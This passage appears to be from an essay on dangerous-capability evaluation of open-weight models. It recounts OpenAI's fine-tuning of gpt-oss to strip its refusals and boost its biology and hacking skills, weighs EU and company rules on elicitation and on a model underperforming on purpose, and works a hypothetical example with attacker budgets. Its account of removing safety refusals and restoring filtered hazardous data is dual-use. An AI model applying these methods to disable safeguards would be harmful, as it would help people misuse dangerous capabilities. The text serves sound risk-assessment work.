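Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues modelled an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and over a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking.

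Wallace and colleagues attribute the overall improvement in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. They didn't need to measure the two separately, because a real attacker would get both. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it remained below the experts even with extra training data aimed at that weakness.

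The gains in hacking were small enough to be due to chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. In simulated computer networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints.

Overall, the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" on its risk scale. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after this training. The researchers also compared it with open models from other companies and found only small advantages in biology. They had not fine-tuned those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

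This is a sensible way to inform a decision about published weights, because it specifies an attacker and a budget. But it can't rule out success by other means, and Wallace and colleagues list several they didn't try. A particularly relevant one is putting back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut back its biology data in the same way. The two performed about equally well in biology. But OpenAI had only halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets, and a network may still learn a fact that appears half as often in its training data. The result is therefore compatible with the stronger effect that O'Brien and colleagues found when they removed nearly all the relevant documents.

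### What the rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* sets standards for elicitation without distinguishing latent from newly taught skills. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it must evaluate these models with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, which can include fine-tuning, and must reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. The elicitation must at least match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the conditions in which the developer expects customers to use it. The standard for misuse concerns what people could make a model do. The standard for expected use, together with the provision on deliberate underperformance, is closer to what the model might do in use.

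A separate rule covers people who modify a model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, they normally take on legal duties as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This is a budget for assigning responsibility, and it would be a poor test of whether a modification is dangerous. In the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, the heaviest fine-tuning used about 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. Full fine-tuning takes roughly as much computing per token as pretraining, so the attack used about 1/1,800 of the original computing and would have needed about 600 times as much to reach the one-third threshold.

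Restoring a suppressed skill with 128 examples would fall even further below the threshold of a third of the original training compute. The rule also doesn't separate elicitation from teaching, since a modification can teach a network thousands of new facts while staying far below that threshold.

Company frameworks generally set their limits by what a model enables people to do. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. For models with published weights, OpenAI says that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. The word "feasibly" limits how much effort testers need to consider, but the standard applies whether or not the model had the skill before it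 was modified.

The EU rules and OpenAI's standard can therefore work without a theory of latent skills. But they depend on realistic estimates of attackers' budgets and skills, which are hard to make when the attackers may not have attempted an attack yet.

### One test result and two decisions

A hypothetical example shows where the distinction still matters. An evaluator tests a model on four-option questions about a dangerous subject. The developer has decided that a score of 60% calls for strict safeguards. The model scores 31% with the best prompts the evaluator can find. After fine-tuning on 300 solved questions, it scores 72% on separate questions that test facts unrelated to those in the training questions.

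Suppose first that the developer will keep the weights private and won't let customers fine-tune the model. To interpret the 72%, the evaluator fine-tunes a comparison network in the same way. This network has the same design, but its training data contained nothing on the subject.

| Comparison network after the same fine-tuning | Likely source of the 72% | Decision for the private model |
|---|---|---|
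| 36% | mostly knowledge already in the model's weights | apply the strict safeguards |
| 70% | the 300 examples, or tricks for answering the test | rely on the 31%, after further tests |

In the first case, the model already had most of the knowledge, and an undiscovered prompt might bring it out. The work of Che and colleagues suggests that such prompts would usually raise the score no higher than fine-tuning did, so the fine-tuned score of 72% is a reasonable cautious estimate. The evaluator should therefore treat the model as above the developer's limit, even though no known prompt gets it past that limit.

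In the second case, the fine-tuning probably supplied whatever raised the score, and customers won't be able to repeat that training. The evaluator should still test the model with relevant documents in the prompt, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such material well. If the score stays low, the developer has a fair case for normal safeguards.

Suppose the developer wants to publish the weights. Anyone could then raise the model's score to 72% for $16,000, at $50 for each solved question plus $1,000 for computing. This is true in both rows of the table, so the evaluator can't use the comparison network to settle the decision. The evaluator needs to know what attackers could do with the best model already public.

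If the public model would cost $400,000 to bring to 60%, publishing the new weights would save an attacker at least $384,000, and the evaluator should advise against it. If the public model reaches 71% for $16,000, the new release adds very little. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding very little, can together reach a dangerous level. The evaluator should therefore report that the new model reaches 72% for $16,000, as well as the one-point difference from the public model.
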